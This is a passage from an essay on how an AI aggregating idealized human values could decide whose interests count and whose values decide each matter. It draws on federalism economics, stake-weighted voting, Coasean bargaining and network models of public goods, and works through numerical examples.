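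*Who Should Decide?* (2024) reaches a similar view by separating who decides from what the deciders should take into account. It uses an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which four men want to marry the same woman. Her choice matters greatly to all of them, and she should consider their feelings, but the choice is hers. Arrhenius replies that the all-affected principle can accommodate this, because a person's freedom to choose whom to marry is important enough to give her a veto. The suitors can still influence her in lesser ways, such as by sending flowers and poems. This reply works, but it makes the principle much less useful as a guide, because we have to know who should decide before we can tell whose interests carry a veto.

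Miller worries partly about bias, because job applicants would vote for themselves. An AI that serves idealized values can give people's interests due consideration without asking them to vote, and it might find that an applicant, on reflection, wants the best candidate to win. But members of a base still get more than consideration. Under Yudkowsky's agreement rule, a few members with strong objections could prevent a decision altogether. It therefore makes sense to separate the footprint from the base. The footprint would list everyone whose gains and losses the AI must take into account, and the base would contain those whose values decide the matter. If 200 people applied for a job, they would all be in the footprint, while the base might be the employer and the future colleagues.

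For local public goods, the two lists should usually be the same. Miller concedes that if a residents' association plans to plant trees and repaint buildings, anyone who lives there should have a say, even though nobody is forcing them to do anything. Olson had a similar kind of case in mind.

Even the right base can choose badly. *Membership within and beyond Borders* (2024) considers migrant workers who would give up basic rights for a better chance of entering a rich country. It holds that some options should be ruled out no matter who takes part, because desperate people will agree to almost anything. Idealization would make the workers better informed but no less desperate.

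### Moral spillovers and Cederborg's fanatics

If moral spillovers count, the power plant will affect anyone with strong moral views on nuclear energy, wherever they live. Governments have handled such feelings in different ways. Economist Writing Every Day's *Federalism in Action* (2024) discusses a study by Strumpf and Oberholzer-Gee of American alcohol laws after national prohibition ended. States where opinion was lopsided tended to set a single policy, while closely divided states left it to local governments. On this account, the divided states were avoiding a political fight, so their choice doesn't show that they considered outsiders' disapproval irrelevant. Janeba's *Moral Federalism* models the opposite tendency, in which a majority that favors restrictions tries to use the national government to impose them on places that want permissive rules.

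Arrhenius would give moral spillovers no weight in private matters. He thinks he should have no power over another person's reading or sex life, even if it disgusts him so much that his well-being suffers. Lagerspetz sees the difficulty as defining harm so that it excludes this kind of distress without telling people what is good for them.

Ignoring moral spillovers also has a drawback, because letting each group decide its own matters can conflict with what everyone prefers, as the economist Amartya Sen proved in 1976. Suppose a risqué show could play in a strict town or a permissive one, or be cancelled. The strict town would most like it cancelled, but would rather host it than let the permissive town enjoy it. The permissive town's first choice is for the strict town to host it, its second is to host it itself, and its last is cancellation. If each town decides whether to host, the strict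 town refuses and the permissive town accepts. The show then plays in the permissive town, though both towns would prefer it to play in the strict one. People who think the strict town's wish to deny its neighbor that enjoyment deserves no weight won't see this as a real loss.

Cederborg's thought experiment about the parliamentary version of CEV, in which delegates bargain under the threat of a lottery, involves much worse wishes. A few fanatics sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst suffering an AI can devise. Their delegates will give up the small chance of inflicting it in return for the certainty of a lesser punishment. The other delegates accept because they fear even a small chance of the worst suffering more than the lesser punishment. That punishment can still be horrifying, as long as the AI could devise something far worse.

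Milder hatred would also let a person demand concessions, and the more harm they want to do, the more they can demand for not doing it. Suppose there are 100 people, and a victory for any of the first 99 would give everyone a future worth 1. The last person only wants to keep everything, so their victory would leave each of the others with 0. The lottery is then worth 0.99 to each of the others, and they would give up at most 1% of their future to avoid it. If the last person instead wanted to hurt them and would leave each with −10, the lottery would be worth 0.99 − 0.10, or 0.89, and they would give up as much as 11%. At −50, they would give up as much as 51%.

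Readers of Cederborg's essay replied that true fanatics are rare and that their hatred might not survive reflection. Cederborg answers that any group would still give the most influence to whichever members most wanted to hurt others, and that reflection could even bring such wishes out. In one example, Jeff campaigns against animal suffering and believes that better-informed people would agree with him. He really wants other people to be morally pure, and when he learns that many would still eat meat after full reflection, he wants them punished.

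Cederborg proposes giving each person meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that refer to them. The rule described earlier, which requires either concern for the person's well-being or the person's approval, is one way to do this. Cederborg considers this influence necessary for a safe design but far from sufficient.

The same rule could help decide which moral spillovers belong in a footprint. A stranger's horror at cruelty to a child would count, because it is concern for the child, but a stranger's disgust at a couple's private life would not, unless the couple approved. The hard case is a believer who objects out of concern for the couple's well-being, because the believer sincerely thinks they are endangering their souls. To exclude this objection, the AI would have to judge well-being by the couple's own idealized values. The rule also doesn't settle how to treat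 disapproval that isn't aimed at any person, such as disapproval of nuclear power.

### Measuring effects by idealized values

An effect's size depends on how much the people it reaches care about it. Suppose a stadium's floodlights would slightly brighten the night sky for 500,000 people. Most would hardly mind, but 300 amateur astronomers would each lose the equivalent of $500 a year. Everyone gets the same amount of extra light, so the AI has to know what people value, not just how much light reaches them. Since it uses idealized values, it also can't just look for telescope owners, because some people without telescopes might care about dark skies if they knew more about them.

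The AI would therefore have to examine the values of 500,000 people to find a base of 300. A random sample wouldn't help much. A sample of 1,000 people has about a 55% chance of missing every astronomer, and the AI would need to sample about 5,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

The AI can study everyone's values to measure their stakes and then let only some of those people decide, so this isn't circular. But having to study everyone means that a small base reduces the AI's work much less than it might have. If moral spillovers count, the AI has to examine all of humankind before it can settle anything, whereas otherwise it could stop at the people the light reaches.

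Yudkowsky's kind of extrapolation makes the problem worse, because it includes how people would influence one another as they matured together. The residents of a street might come to want different things depending on whether the AI extrapolated them alone or along with the rest of their city. The AI needs to know their values to decide who belongs in the base, but those values may depend on who else is in it. It could start with a guess and repeat the calculation, but the answer might never settle.

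The political theorist Frederick Whelan raised a different regress. Before the affected people can decide anything, someone has to decide who they are, and that decision seems to need its own voters. Arrhenius answers that theory and evidence settle what counts as being affected, just as utilitarians don't use the principle of maximizing well-being to settle what well-being is. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, add that a vote can be democratic even if its rules weren't adopted democratically. For example, if a departing monarch leaves behind fair voting rules, a decision made under them is still democratic. These replies deal with the regress, but reasonable people will still disagree about the right theory. Arrhenius suggests that, ideally, everyone would vote once on what counts as being affected, which is much like having a wide base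 adopt the rule.

Idealization may also enlarge footprints by making people care more about distant strangers. In the dam example, the town gains $1 million a year and the people downstream lose $3 million, for a net loss of $2 million. Suppose each of the world's other 8 billion people, once idealized, cared about a stranger's dollar one-millionth as much as their own. The dam would then be as bad for each of them as losing $2 a year, or $16 billion a year in total, and the base would include everyone.

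Concern spread this evenly wouldn't change the decision, because it favors the same choice as the original gains and losses, but uneven concern could. If outsiders cared four times as much about the town as about the people downstream, each would value the dam at $4 − $3, or $1. Their combined $8 billion would outweigh the direct loss of $2 million, and the AI would build a dam that left the people it physically affects worse off. Cederborg's rule wouldn't prevent this, since it accepts concern for other people's well-being. It would be safer to leave such concern out of the footprint and count only what each person gains or loses directly. People who came to care about strangers could still act on that concern whenever they were in a base.

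### How the measurer can steer the result

Whoever decides which effects count can often choose the outcome as well. Suppose that, besides the people already described, six million people elsewhere approve of nuclear power and ten million disapprove. If everyone in the base counts equally and follows their own preference, the decision about the plant reverses each time another kind of effect is added:

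| Effects that count | In favor | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air, traffic and the shoreline | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | Build |
| The same, plus the accident risk | 1,000,000 | 2,020,000 | Refuse |
| The same, plus prices | 4,000,000 | 2,030,000 | Build |
| The same, plus moral spillovers | 10,000,000 | 12,030,000 | Refuse |

Excluding construction costs, the plant's total benefit is positive in each of the first three rows, so weighting people by their stakes would prevent the first two reversals. But someone would still have to choose the probability of an accident, the value of a spoiled shoreline and the smallest effect worth counting.

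Choosing the scale used to compare people is another way to influence the result. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers an AI that rescales everyone's preferences to have the same variance, a measure of spread, and then maximizes their sum. This can favor people who care intensely about a few outcomes and very little about the rest. Suppose the AI sets the scale using 10,000 outcomes. For someone who likes half of them and dislikes the other half, a variance of 1 puts the two halves 2 units apart. For someone who cares about only one outcome, the same variance puts that outcome about 100 units from the rest. In a choice involving that outcome, the second person's stake would look 50 times as large as the first person's, and changing the list of outcomes would change the ratio.

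Setting the standards before anyone knows which choices they will apply to would make this kind of steering harder. An AI could also borrow Goodin's idea of an appeals body and let people excluded from a base appeal to a wider base. Most of them would never learn that a decision concerned them, so a second system, independent of the one that drew up the footprint, would have to look for them and appeal on their behalf.

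## Step two: turn the effects into membership, weights or payments

Once the AI knows who stands to gain or lose from a choice, and how much, it has to decide what those stakes entitle people to. People outside the group that would normally decide could become full members of the base, or they could have influence in proportion to their stakes. Or they could stay outside, and the group could pay for the harm it does them.

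### Membership with a cutoff

The simplest rule admits everyone whose stake reaches a certain size. Suppose a town is considering a quarry, and the AI admits anyone who would gain or lose at least $100 a year. Ana would lose $101 to noise and dust, so she joins the base with the same standing as the quarry's owner, who would gain a fortune. Her neighbor Ben would lose $99, so he has no say.

People who design projects can also exploit this jump. Suppose the quarry would bring 300 people $110 a year each, or $33,000 in total, and would cost 400 others $105 each, or $42,000. If members of the base count equally and follow their own interests, the quarry loses by 400 to 300, which is the right result. Now suppose the owner adds a cheap dust screen that lowers each loss to $95. The 400 then fall outside the base, and the quarry wins by 300 to 0, although the total loss of $38,000 still exceeds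 the gain.

A cutoff has the advantage of needing only rough measurements, since errors matter only for people near the line. Letting influence rise gradually, from none at $50 to full membership at $150, would remove the jump, but the AI would have to measure more carefully and give people different weights. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, point out that every election already weights people differently, giving citizens a weight of one and everyone else zero.

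### Weights in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would make each person's power over a decision proportional to their stake in it. Someone with nothing at stake gets no power, so the rule determines both who belongs and how much each member counts. Equal votes are right when stakes are equal, as in Arrhenius's example, where each of three people stands to gain or lose one unit.

When the choice is between options *x* and *y*, person *i* has the weight

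*w*ᵢ(*x*, *y*) = |*f*(*I*ᵢ(*x*)) − *f*(*I*ᵢ(*y*))|,

where *I*ᵢ(*x*) measures how well option *x* serves that person's interests. The function *f* can give priority to people who are worse off. If *f* is the square root, for instance, someone who goes from 1 to 4 has a weight of 1, while someone who goes from 100 to 109 has a weight of only about 0.44. If *f* leaves the numbers unchanged, the weight is simply the gap between the two outcomes.

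Suppose three neighbors share a yard and are choosing what to put in it:

| | Garden | Playground | Parking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Carla | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 8 | 4 |

If each person has one vote, the majority preferences form a cycle. Ana and Carla prefer the garden to the playground, Ana and Ben prefer the playground to parking, and Ben and Carla prefer parking to the garden. With stake weights, the playground beats the garden by 3 to 2 and parking by 6 to 2, while the garden beats parking by 6 to 3. This is the same order as the totals. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that the two orders always match if people vote for their own interests, because an option wins exactly when its supporters would gain more than its opponents would lose.

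Each pair of options needs its own weights. Ana has only 1 unit at stake between the garden and the playground but 6 between the garden and parking, so a single weight for the whole decision would misrepresent her stakes.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a government that can measure stakes may still need a vote, because it may know roughly how much an issue matters to people without knowing which side they are on. An AI that extrapolates people's values would know both, so it could skip the vote, add up the stakes behind each option and choose the one with the highest total. It would make the same choice with a base of all humankind as with a narrow one, since adding people with no stake leaves every total unchanged, provided that it counted only direct effects and left out moral spillovers.

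This depends on measuring everyone's stakes on the same scale. If the AI had multiplied all of Carla's numbers by five, her preferences would be the same, but the totals would be 11 for the garden, 8 for the playground and 12 for parking, and the playground would fall from first place to last. Arrhenius's example also assumes that the numbers are comparable between people. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think the scale has to come from a theory of social justice that includes an account of human flourishing, so strong feelings alone don't give a person more weight. But people who disagree about justice will also disagree about the weights.

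Unequal weights may also seem to treat some people as inferior. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject John Stuart Mill's plan to give educated people extra votes, but they consider it more disrespectful to let people who barely care about a matter overrule those whose lives depend on it. *Who Should Decide?* likewise concludes that someone who values democracy as a way for people to relate as equals can accept departures from one person, one vote.

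If votes were weighted by stake, the footbridge that the city's voters rejected would pass, because its 3,000 users would gain $360,000 after tax, while the other 7,000 voters would lose $210,000. But those 7,000 would still have to pay for a bridge they will never use.

### Subsidies and charges

Another approach keeps the same base but changes the prices its members face, as the matching grants Oates recommended do. Suppose 30% of the benefit of a town's mosquito control goes to people outside the town. Each round of spraying costs $100 and brings less benefit than the last. The town should keep spraying until a round is worth only $100 in total, $70 to the town and $30 to outsiders. If the town pays the full cost, it stops too early, as with the sewage works. A 30% subsidy lowers its cost to $70 a round, so it continues to the right point.

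If a share *s* of the benefit of the last unit falls outside the jurisdiction, the grant should cover a share *s* of the cost. Governments often state the grant as an amount per dollar of local money, which is *s*/(1 − *s*), or about 43 cents when *s* is 0.3. This amount rises steeply as *s* approaches 1. Agrawal and colleagues note that if outside effects are large enough to make the required amount infinite, the central government would have to provide the service itself.

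The grant has to lower the price of the particular activity. Oates (1982), in *The New Federalism*, explains why a lump sum wouldn't work. If someone gives you $100 a month for food, you can spend $100 less of your own money on food and use it for something else. Likewise, if an AI gave a street ten extra hours for projects that help its neighbors, the street might move ten of its own hours elsewhere. The AI would do better to deduct only 42 minutes from the street's allowance for each hour spent on a project with 30% of its benefits outside the street. Under fiscal equivalence, the other 18 minutes should come from the allowances of the outsiders who benefit.

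There is little evidence for matching grants. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study in which some Canadian provinces spent less on the affected programs, relative to other provinces, after the national government capped its matching grants to them. This suggests that such grants change behavior, but Agrawal and colleagues know of no study that measures whether they leave people better off.

When a decision harms outsiders, a charge replaces the subsidy. If the town had to pay $3 million a year for the damage its dam would do downstream, it would refuse to build, even if the AI consulted only the town's residents. The AI would still have to study the people downstream to set the charge.

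### Bargaining between groups

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining took little money or effort, the people involved could settle such conflicts themselves. Suppose the people downstream have a right to the river as it is. The town would have to pay them at least $3 million a year for permission to build, and the dam is worth only $1 million a year to it. If the town instead has a right to build, the people downstream can pay it between $1 million and $3 million a year not to build. The town doesn't build the dam in either case, but in the second the people downstream are at least $1 million a year poorer.

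Bargaining is rarely that cheap. When the town has the right to build, an agreement would leave the two sides $2 million a year better off, or $6.67 for each of the 300,000 people downstream. If finding these people, agreeing on terms and collecting their payments costs more than that, the two sides won't reach an agreement and the town will build. Each person downstream also has a reason to let the others pay.

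Krier expects AI agents to remove most of these costs. For example, a family whose child has asthma could have its agent charge diesel trucks a high price to enter the street. A delivery company's agent would then pay this "clean air fee" to the residents or choose another route. In an emergency, the residents' agents could drop the fee. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could quickly agree on a joint price.

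Krier acknowledges that before anyone can bargain, someone has to decide whether people start with a right to make noise or a right to quiet. Krier would begin with existing law and change it democratically. The starting point can also affect the final decision, because people often demand far more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. Krier leaves open whether agents should correct for this. An AI that served idealized values would have to determine whether each person would, on reflection, endorse the higher price.

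Wealth is another problem, since a poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute only because the farmer needs cash now. Krier suggests public vouchers for agents, a basic allowance of computing power and, for matters such as the character of a neighborhood, equal votes in place of money. Equal votes would protect the poor, but someone would then have to decide which matters go to a vote and who votes on them, so the problem of choosing a base would return for the decisions people care about most.

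Holdouts are a third difficulty. If a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street, any one of them can demand a very large payment. Krier proposes a bargaining club in which each homeowner privately states the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns these figures into one offer with the same payment for everyone. Krier says that a homeowner who overstated their figure wouldn't be paid more and could make the deal fail.

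This isn't always true. Suppose a developer would pay 100 households up to $10,000 each. Ninety-nine would accept $5,000 and one would accept $6,000. If everyone must agree, the last household sets the price, so it can claim to need $9,000 and collect an extra $3,000. If the club needs only 90 households to agree, the price can stay at $5,000, but the last household then has to accept $1,000 less than its loss is worth. Krier's other remedy is to tax people on the price they claim, which makes exaggeration expensive but also penalizes people who really do value their homes that much.

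Finally, bargaining cannot handle some risks. Krier leaves threats such as the release of a pathogen to the state, which must also enforce agents' agreements. Even an honest company may be unable to pay for a catastrophe. The nuclear accident considered earlier would cost the plant's neighbors $1 trillion in total. The owner could perhaps pay them in advance for the risk, but could never compensate them afterwards.

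Agents also have to know what their users want. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, agree that agents could make it much easier to find prices, negotiate, write contracts and check compliance. But a person may be unable to state all their preferences, and an agent may misunderstand the ones they do state. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, whereas a buyer may care about dozens of things, and small errors about each can add up. Agents could therefore negotiate a fee for diesel trucks much more easily than the character of a neighborhood. Shahidi and colleagues also warn that easy communication could flood markets with offers and that sellers could obscure their prices. They consider it an open question whether people would be better off overall.

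### When a price and a weight lead to the same choice

Charging a group for the losses it causes and giving the losers stake weights often lead to the same decision. With a full charge, the group goes ahead only if its gains exceed everyone else's losses. Stake weights give the same result if a dollar matters equally to everyone and the AI prices every option correctly. A flat $3 million charge for any dam would be incorrect pricing, because it would also stop a small dam that brought the town $600,000 and did only $200,000 of damage.

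Weights and payments can give different answers when a dollar matters more to some people than to others. Suppose a project would bring 1,000 well-off residents $100 each and cost 1,000 poorer outsiders $60 each. If the residents were charged for the harm, they would pay $60,000, still gain $40,000, and go ahead. But if a dollar matters twice as much to the outsiders, an AI using weights would count 100,000 for the project and 120,000 against, and would refuse it.

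If the charge goes into a general fund, the outsiders lose $60 each, and the stake-weighted decision against the project was correct. If the charge goes to the outsiders, they end up no worse off and the residents still gain $40 each, so a stake-weighted decision would also favor the project with this payment attached. Payment can therefore allow worthwhile projects that weights alone would rule out.

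Money can't make up for every loss, though. People whose valley would disappear under a reservoir might not, on reflection, accept any sum for their ancestors' graves. Any price would be either arbitrary or so high that it amounted to a veto, so it would be more honest to put these people in the base. The same goes for anyone the AI can't reliably pay. For ordinary losses that money can replace, such as a few dollars' worth of noise or lost fish, paying the people affected seems better than enlarging the base, because it also settles who bears the cost.

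### Whose presence makes an agreement possible

Groups can also compensate one another with favors instead of money. *A Network Approach to Public Goods* (Elliott and Golub, 2019) gives a way to find whose participation such an exchange depends on. Its example has three towns, X, Y and Z, from west to east. The wind carries smoke east, so X can help Y and Z by polluting less, and Y can help Z. A river carries Z's waste west to X. No town gains enough from cleaning up alone to make it worthwhile, but Z could clean the river for X, and X could cut its smoke in return.

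The method begins with a matrix of marginal benefits, a table of what a little more effort by each group would be worth to each of the others. The entry *B*ᵢⱼ is the amount of its own effort that group *i* would give for one more unit of effort from group *j*. Suppose communities A and B can help each other a lot, while C has weak links to both:

| Benefit to | From A's effort | From B's effort | From C's effort |
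|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 1.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

If A and B each put in $1,000 of effort, each receives $1,200 of benefit, or 1.2 times what it put in. This ratio is the largest eigenvalue of the pair's matrix, which in this setting is the best return that every member can get at the same time. Elliott and Golub prove that when nobody has yet made an effort, some joint effort can benefit everyone if the largest eigenvalue is above 1. Otherwise, no effort can help anyone without hurting someone else.

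To include C, let A and B each put in 1 unit and C put in *x*. A and B each receive 1.2 + 0.1*x*, and C receives 0.2. For everyone to get the same return *λ*, we need *λ* = 1.2 + 0.1*x* and *λx* = 0.2, which together give

*λ*² − 1.2*λ* − 0.02 = 0.

The positive solution is about 1.216, and *x* is about 0.164. If A and B put in $1,000 each and C puts in $164, A and B each receive about $1,216 and C receives about $200. Including C raises the common return from 20 cents to 21.6 cents on the dollar, which may not justify the trouble of negotiating with a third party.

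Elliott and Golub call a participant essential if removing it lowers the largest eigenvalue from above 1 to below 1. Without C, the eigenvalue is 1.200, so A and B can still reach an agreement. Without A, it falls to 0.1, because B and C have too little to offer each other. A and B are essential, and C is not.

A participant who contributes little can be essential too. In one of Elliott and Golub's examples, three players can provide one another with benefits of 5, 6 and 7 per unit of effort, but the player with the most to give gets nothing from the other two. A fourth player can give each of the others only 0.5, but is the only one who can help that player. Without the fourth player, no agreement can benefit everyone.

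The method can also show when splitting a negotiation would cost little. Suppose that once the three communities have reached an efficient agreement, a further unit of effort by A or B is worth 0.98 to the other, while C's links are still 0.1. The largest eigenvalue is now 1, so no change could benefit everyone. In one such agreement, A and B contribute 1 unit each and C contributes 0.2, in proportion to what each gains from the others' efforts. In a 2021 summary of their work, Elliott and Golub give an upper limit on what it would cost to keep everyone to an agreement if the groups negotiated separately. For separating C from A and B, the limit is 0.24 units, or about 11% of their total effort. The cost depends on the value of a little more effort, so a split can cost little even between groups that do a great deal for each other overall.

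Usefully, this approach doesn't require a common scale for people's interests, because multiplying all of one community's benefits and costs by five leaves the matrix unchanged. But the method assumes that the groups know one another's preferences, can commit to what they promise and can help one another only by making more effort. It also applies only to small changes, so it doesn't measure how much the groups would gain in total.

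Most importantly, it doesn't measure anyone's stake. Suppose every dollar of effort by A or B were worth $5 to C, but C could do nothing for them in return. The largest eigenvalue for all three would be 1.200, the same as if C didn't exist. The people below the dam are in C's position. Each dollar the town gives up by not building is worth $3 to them, but unless they can pay, they have nothing to offer in return. A trade in favors therefore wouldn't stop the dam, although stake weights would. An AI that used this method to choose its base could leave out the people with the most to lose. It should first use the footprint to settle whose losses count, then use the matrix to plan who needs to negotiate with whom.

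## Step three: weigh spillovers against differences in values

If every group paid for the harm it did to outsiders and received payment for the good it did them, an AI could keep its bases narrow. But payments won't cover some spillovers, because the AI can't price them or can't collect from everyone involved. A narrow base then ignores people who bear part of the effects. A wide base includes them, but if everyone gets the same outcome, it will suit some groups badly. The AI can use Oates's model to work out which mistake is smaller.

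### Two districts that share their parks

Besley and Coate (1999), in *Centralized Versus Decentralized Provision Of Local Public Goods*, set out a version of the model with two equally large districts, before dropping its assumption that a central government must treat both alike. Suppose the public good is parks, and people sometimes visit the parks in the other district. The welfare of a person in district *i* is

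(1 − *λ*) ln *x* + *λ*[(1 − *κ*) ln *g*ᵢ + *κ* ln *g*ⱼ].

- *x* is what the person has left to spend after paying for parks.
- *g*ᵢ is the amount of parks in the person's own district, and *g*ⱼ is the amount in the other one.
- *λ* is how much the person cares about parks compared with private spending, from 0 to 1.
- *κ* measures the spillover. At 0, people care only about their own district's parks, and at ½ they care equally about both.
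- ln is the natural logarithm, which makes each additional unit worth less than the one before.

Everyone has the same income *y*, and a unit of parks costs each resident of the district *p*. Let *m*ᵢ be the average of *λ* in district *i*. Replacing *λ* with *m*ᵢ gives the district's average welfare.

Under local choice, each district pays for its own parks and picks the amount that is best for its own residents, taking the other district's parks as given. The result is

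*g*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ(1 − *κ*)*y* / [(1 − *m*ᵢ*κ*)*p*].

A central government that must give both districts the same amount, and that wants the highest total welfare, chooses

*g* = (*m*₁ + *m*₂)*y* / (2*p*).

The spillover appears only in the local solution. As *κ* rises, residents benefit less from their own district's parks, so the district, which ignores the benefit to visitors, builds fewer. The central government counts everyone's benefit, and because both districts have the same amount of parks, welfare doesn't depend on which ones people visit.

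Without a spillover, the model gives the same result as Oates's theorem. Besley and Coate show that if the districts care equally about parks on average, any spillover makes the uniform level better. If the districts differ, local choice either stays better however large the spillover gets, or stays better only until *κ* reaches a critical level above zero, above which the uniform level is better.

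### A worked example

Let income and price both be 1, so that the amount of parks is also the share of income spent on them. Residents of one district care little about parks (*m*₁ = 0.1), and residents of the other care much more (*m*₂ = 0.4). The uniform level is 0.25.

| Arrangement | Parks, low district | Parks, keen district | Welfare, low district | Welfare, keen district | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
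| Local, *κ* = 0 | 0.100 | 0.400 | −0.325 | −0.673 | −0.998 |
| Local, *κ* = 0.25 | 0.077 | 0.333 | −0.292 | −0.829 | −1.121 |
| Local, *κ* = 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.250 | −0.265 | −1.039 | −1.304 |
| Uniform, any *κ* | 0.250 | 0.250 | −0.398 | −0.727 | −1.125 |

The welfare figures are negative because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, but only the differences between them matter. Without spillovers, local choice is ahead by 0.127, and everyone's income would have to be about 6.5% higher under the uniform level to make up the difference. The two arrangements are almost equal at a spillover of 0.25, and the uniform level is better above about 0.256. At 0.5, the uniform level is ahead by 0.179, and incomes would have to be 9.4% higher under local choice to make up the difference.

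Local choice gets worse partly because each district cuts its spending and relies on the other's parks, but this free riding accounts for only about a third of the fall from −0.998 to −1.304. If the districts had kept spending 0.1 and 0.4, the total at a spillover of 0.5 would still have dropped to −1.206. Most of the fall happens because people who are keen on parks now get half their enjoyment from a district that builds few. That district's residents gain from their neighbor's parks, but they care too little about parks for this to offset the keen district's loss.

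The more the districts differ, the more spillover it takes to justify treating them alike. If the averages were 0.2 and 0.3, the uniform level would still be 0.25, but it would become the better choice at a spillover of about 0.17.

In this comparison, unlike in Oates's proof, the AI must weigh one district's gain against the other's loss. The low district prefers local choice at every level of spillover in the table, and even at 0.5 it would lose 0.132 from the switch to a uniform level. The switch is justified only because the keen district gains 0.312, and only if the two figures are on the same scale. An AI that measured the two districts' welfare differently would find a different critical level.

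### When more spillover helps local choice

In Besley and Coate's formula, a higher *κ* moves a fixed amount of interest from one district's parks to the other's. A spillover can also be a pure addition, as when one town's mosquito control reduces the number of mosquitoes in the next town without becoming any less useful at home. Koethenbuerger (2007), in *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”*, models this kind. Each district consumes everything it provides plus a fraction *α* of what the other provides:

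*G*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ + *αg*ⱼ.

A higher *α* now makes people better off under both arrangements, so its effect on the comparison depends on which improves faster. More benefit spills over when more of the good is provided, so local choice improves faster whenever the two districts together provide more than the central government would.

Suppose consuming *G* units is worth 2*θ*√*G* to a district and each unit costs 1, where *θ* measures how much the district likes the good. If *θ* is 2 in one district and 4 in the other, they choose 4 and 16 units, or 20 in total. The best uniform level is 9 units each, or 18 in total. The results are:

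| Spillover *α* | Welfare, local choice | Welfare, uniform level | Advantage of local choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.00 | 18.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.05 | 20.95 | 18.90 | 2.05 |
| 0.2 | 23.33 | 21.60 | 1.73 |

A small spillover slightly increases the advantage of local choice. As the spillover grows, the districts provide less and the central government provides more, so the advantage begins to shrink.

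A larger spillover can increase the advantage of local choice only if additional units lose their value slowly, so that the district that values the good more buys much more than the uniform level. This doesn't happen with logarithmic benefits, because the two arrangements then involve the same total spending when there is no spillover. Koethenbuerger also proves that the advantage can grow only while local choice is already better. Once the uniform level becomes better, a larger spillover never reverses this, at least as long as both districts provide some of the good. There is therefore still a critical level of spillover, but an AI shouldn't treat every small spillover as an argument for a wider base.

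### If people can move

Oates's comparison assumes that nobody moves. Bloch and Zenginobuz (2011), in *Oates' Decentralization Theorem with Household Mobility*, let some people move between two identical jurisdictions and find that this strengthens the case for central provision. Under local choice, each jurisdiction keeps its taxes down to attract residents, so both provide less of the public good. Their central government can provide different levels in each jurisdiction. One jurisdiction, picked at random, controls it, taxes everyone and provides the public good only at home. People who can move then go there, so fewer lose out.

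Suppose each unit of the good adds 1 to a person's welfare, a tax of *τ* takes away *τ*², and 40% of what one jurisdiction provides also reaches the other. If nobody can move, average welfare is 0.45 under local choice and 0.40 under central provision. Now suppose half the people can move, at personal costs spread evenly between 0 and 2. Average welfare falls slightly to 0.443 under local choice and rises to 0.58 under central provision. Most of the effect in this example comes from people escaping a government that treats them badly. Bloch and Zenginobuz's measure of welfare also leaves out the cost of moving. Subtracting it would reduce the 0.58 to 0.49.

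Other models reach different conclusions. Agrawal and colleagues describe one by Wellisch, which they regard as an exception to the general rule. In it, communities pay each other to prevent unwanted migration, and these payments also lead them to provide the right amount of public goods despite the spillovers. In practice, countries have not followed Bloch and Zenginobuz's advice. They cite an index of decentralization for 48 large countries that rose from 1.03 in 1975 to 1.94 in 1995, while workers were becoming more mobile. They call this a puzzle and suspect the reasons were political.

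For an AI's bases, the first of these effects mostly disappears, because a base has no taxes to lower and doesn't compete for members. The second still matters, because a badly fitting outcome from a wide base does less damage when people can easily escape it. People who dislike a citywide noise rule can move to another city, but they can't escape a decision about the atmosphere.

### Bases of intermediate size

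An AI could also follow the values of several groups but not of everybody. *International Unions*, by Alesina, Angeloni and Etro, extends the trade-off to many countries that can form a union. Members benefit from one another's spending, but they must all adopt the policy that the median member chooses. A country joins if this benefit is worth more to it than the freedom to set its own policy. The resulting union contains countries with similar preferences, and larger spillovers can make it grow but never shrink.

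They also compare two constitutions. In one, the union decides everything centrally. In the other, its members first vote on which policies to centralize and leave the rest to each country. The second union is at least as large and centralizes no more policies, and a majority of its members prefer it. Countries that are unsure about joining are more willing to join when they know the union will stay out of matters with small spillovers. This supports choosing a base decision by decision, since people should be more willing to accept a wide base for the climate if it doesn't also decide their street's noise rule.

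But it would be dangerous for an AI to choose whom to include the way these unions select their members. In the model, only members receive spillovers, so a country that stays out is unaffected. The people below the dam, however, would be affected whether or not they were in the base. If the AI built its bases out of people with similar values, it might leave them out because they disagree with the town. Similarity is a good reason to give a group its own answer only when the group's choice has little effect on anyone else.

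### Disagreement under an agreement rule

In these models, a central decider always does something, and disagreement makes the compromise fit less well. An AI that follows Yudkowsky's agreement rule may do nothing at all. The earlier example of two town libraries, in which each town loses *d*² dollars a week when the opening hours are *d* away from what it wants, shows how much this matters. A library that never opens is then as bad as one that misses the preferred hours by their full number. The table gives the two towns' combined weekly loss for different ways of deciding:

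| How the hours are set | Towns want 35 and 45 hours | Towns want 20 and 60 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Each town gets its own hours | $0 | $0 |
| Both get the best compromise, 40 hours | $50 | $800 |
| Both get only the hours that both want | $100 | $1,600 |
| Neither library opens, because the towns disagree on the hours | $3,250 | $4,000 |

If the AI compromises, a small disagreement costs little and a large one costs sixteen times as much. If it insists on agreement about the exact hours, even a small disagreement costs $3,250, and a much larger one costs only $750 more. Whether people disagree at all then matters much more than how far apart they are. The loss depends mainly on how valuable the action would have been, so a wide base is most harmful where people badly need something but want different versions of it.

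The third row uses a milder reading of the rule. Both towns want the library open for at least 20 hours, so the AI could provide those and stop where the first town begins to object. Arbital supports this flexibility with an example in which two people want different juices and the AI can bring only one. It suggests finding a juice that one of them likes and the other doesn't mind, and tossing a coin if necessary. Bringing no juice because the two don't fully agree would misunderstand what it means to help. This reading makes the agreement rule much more like an ordinary compromise and weakens the case for narrow bases.

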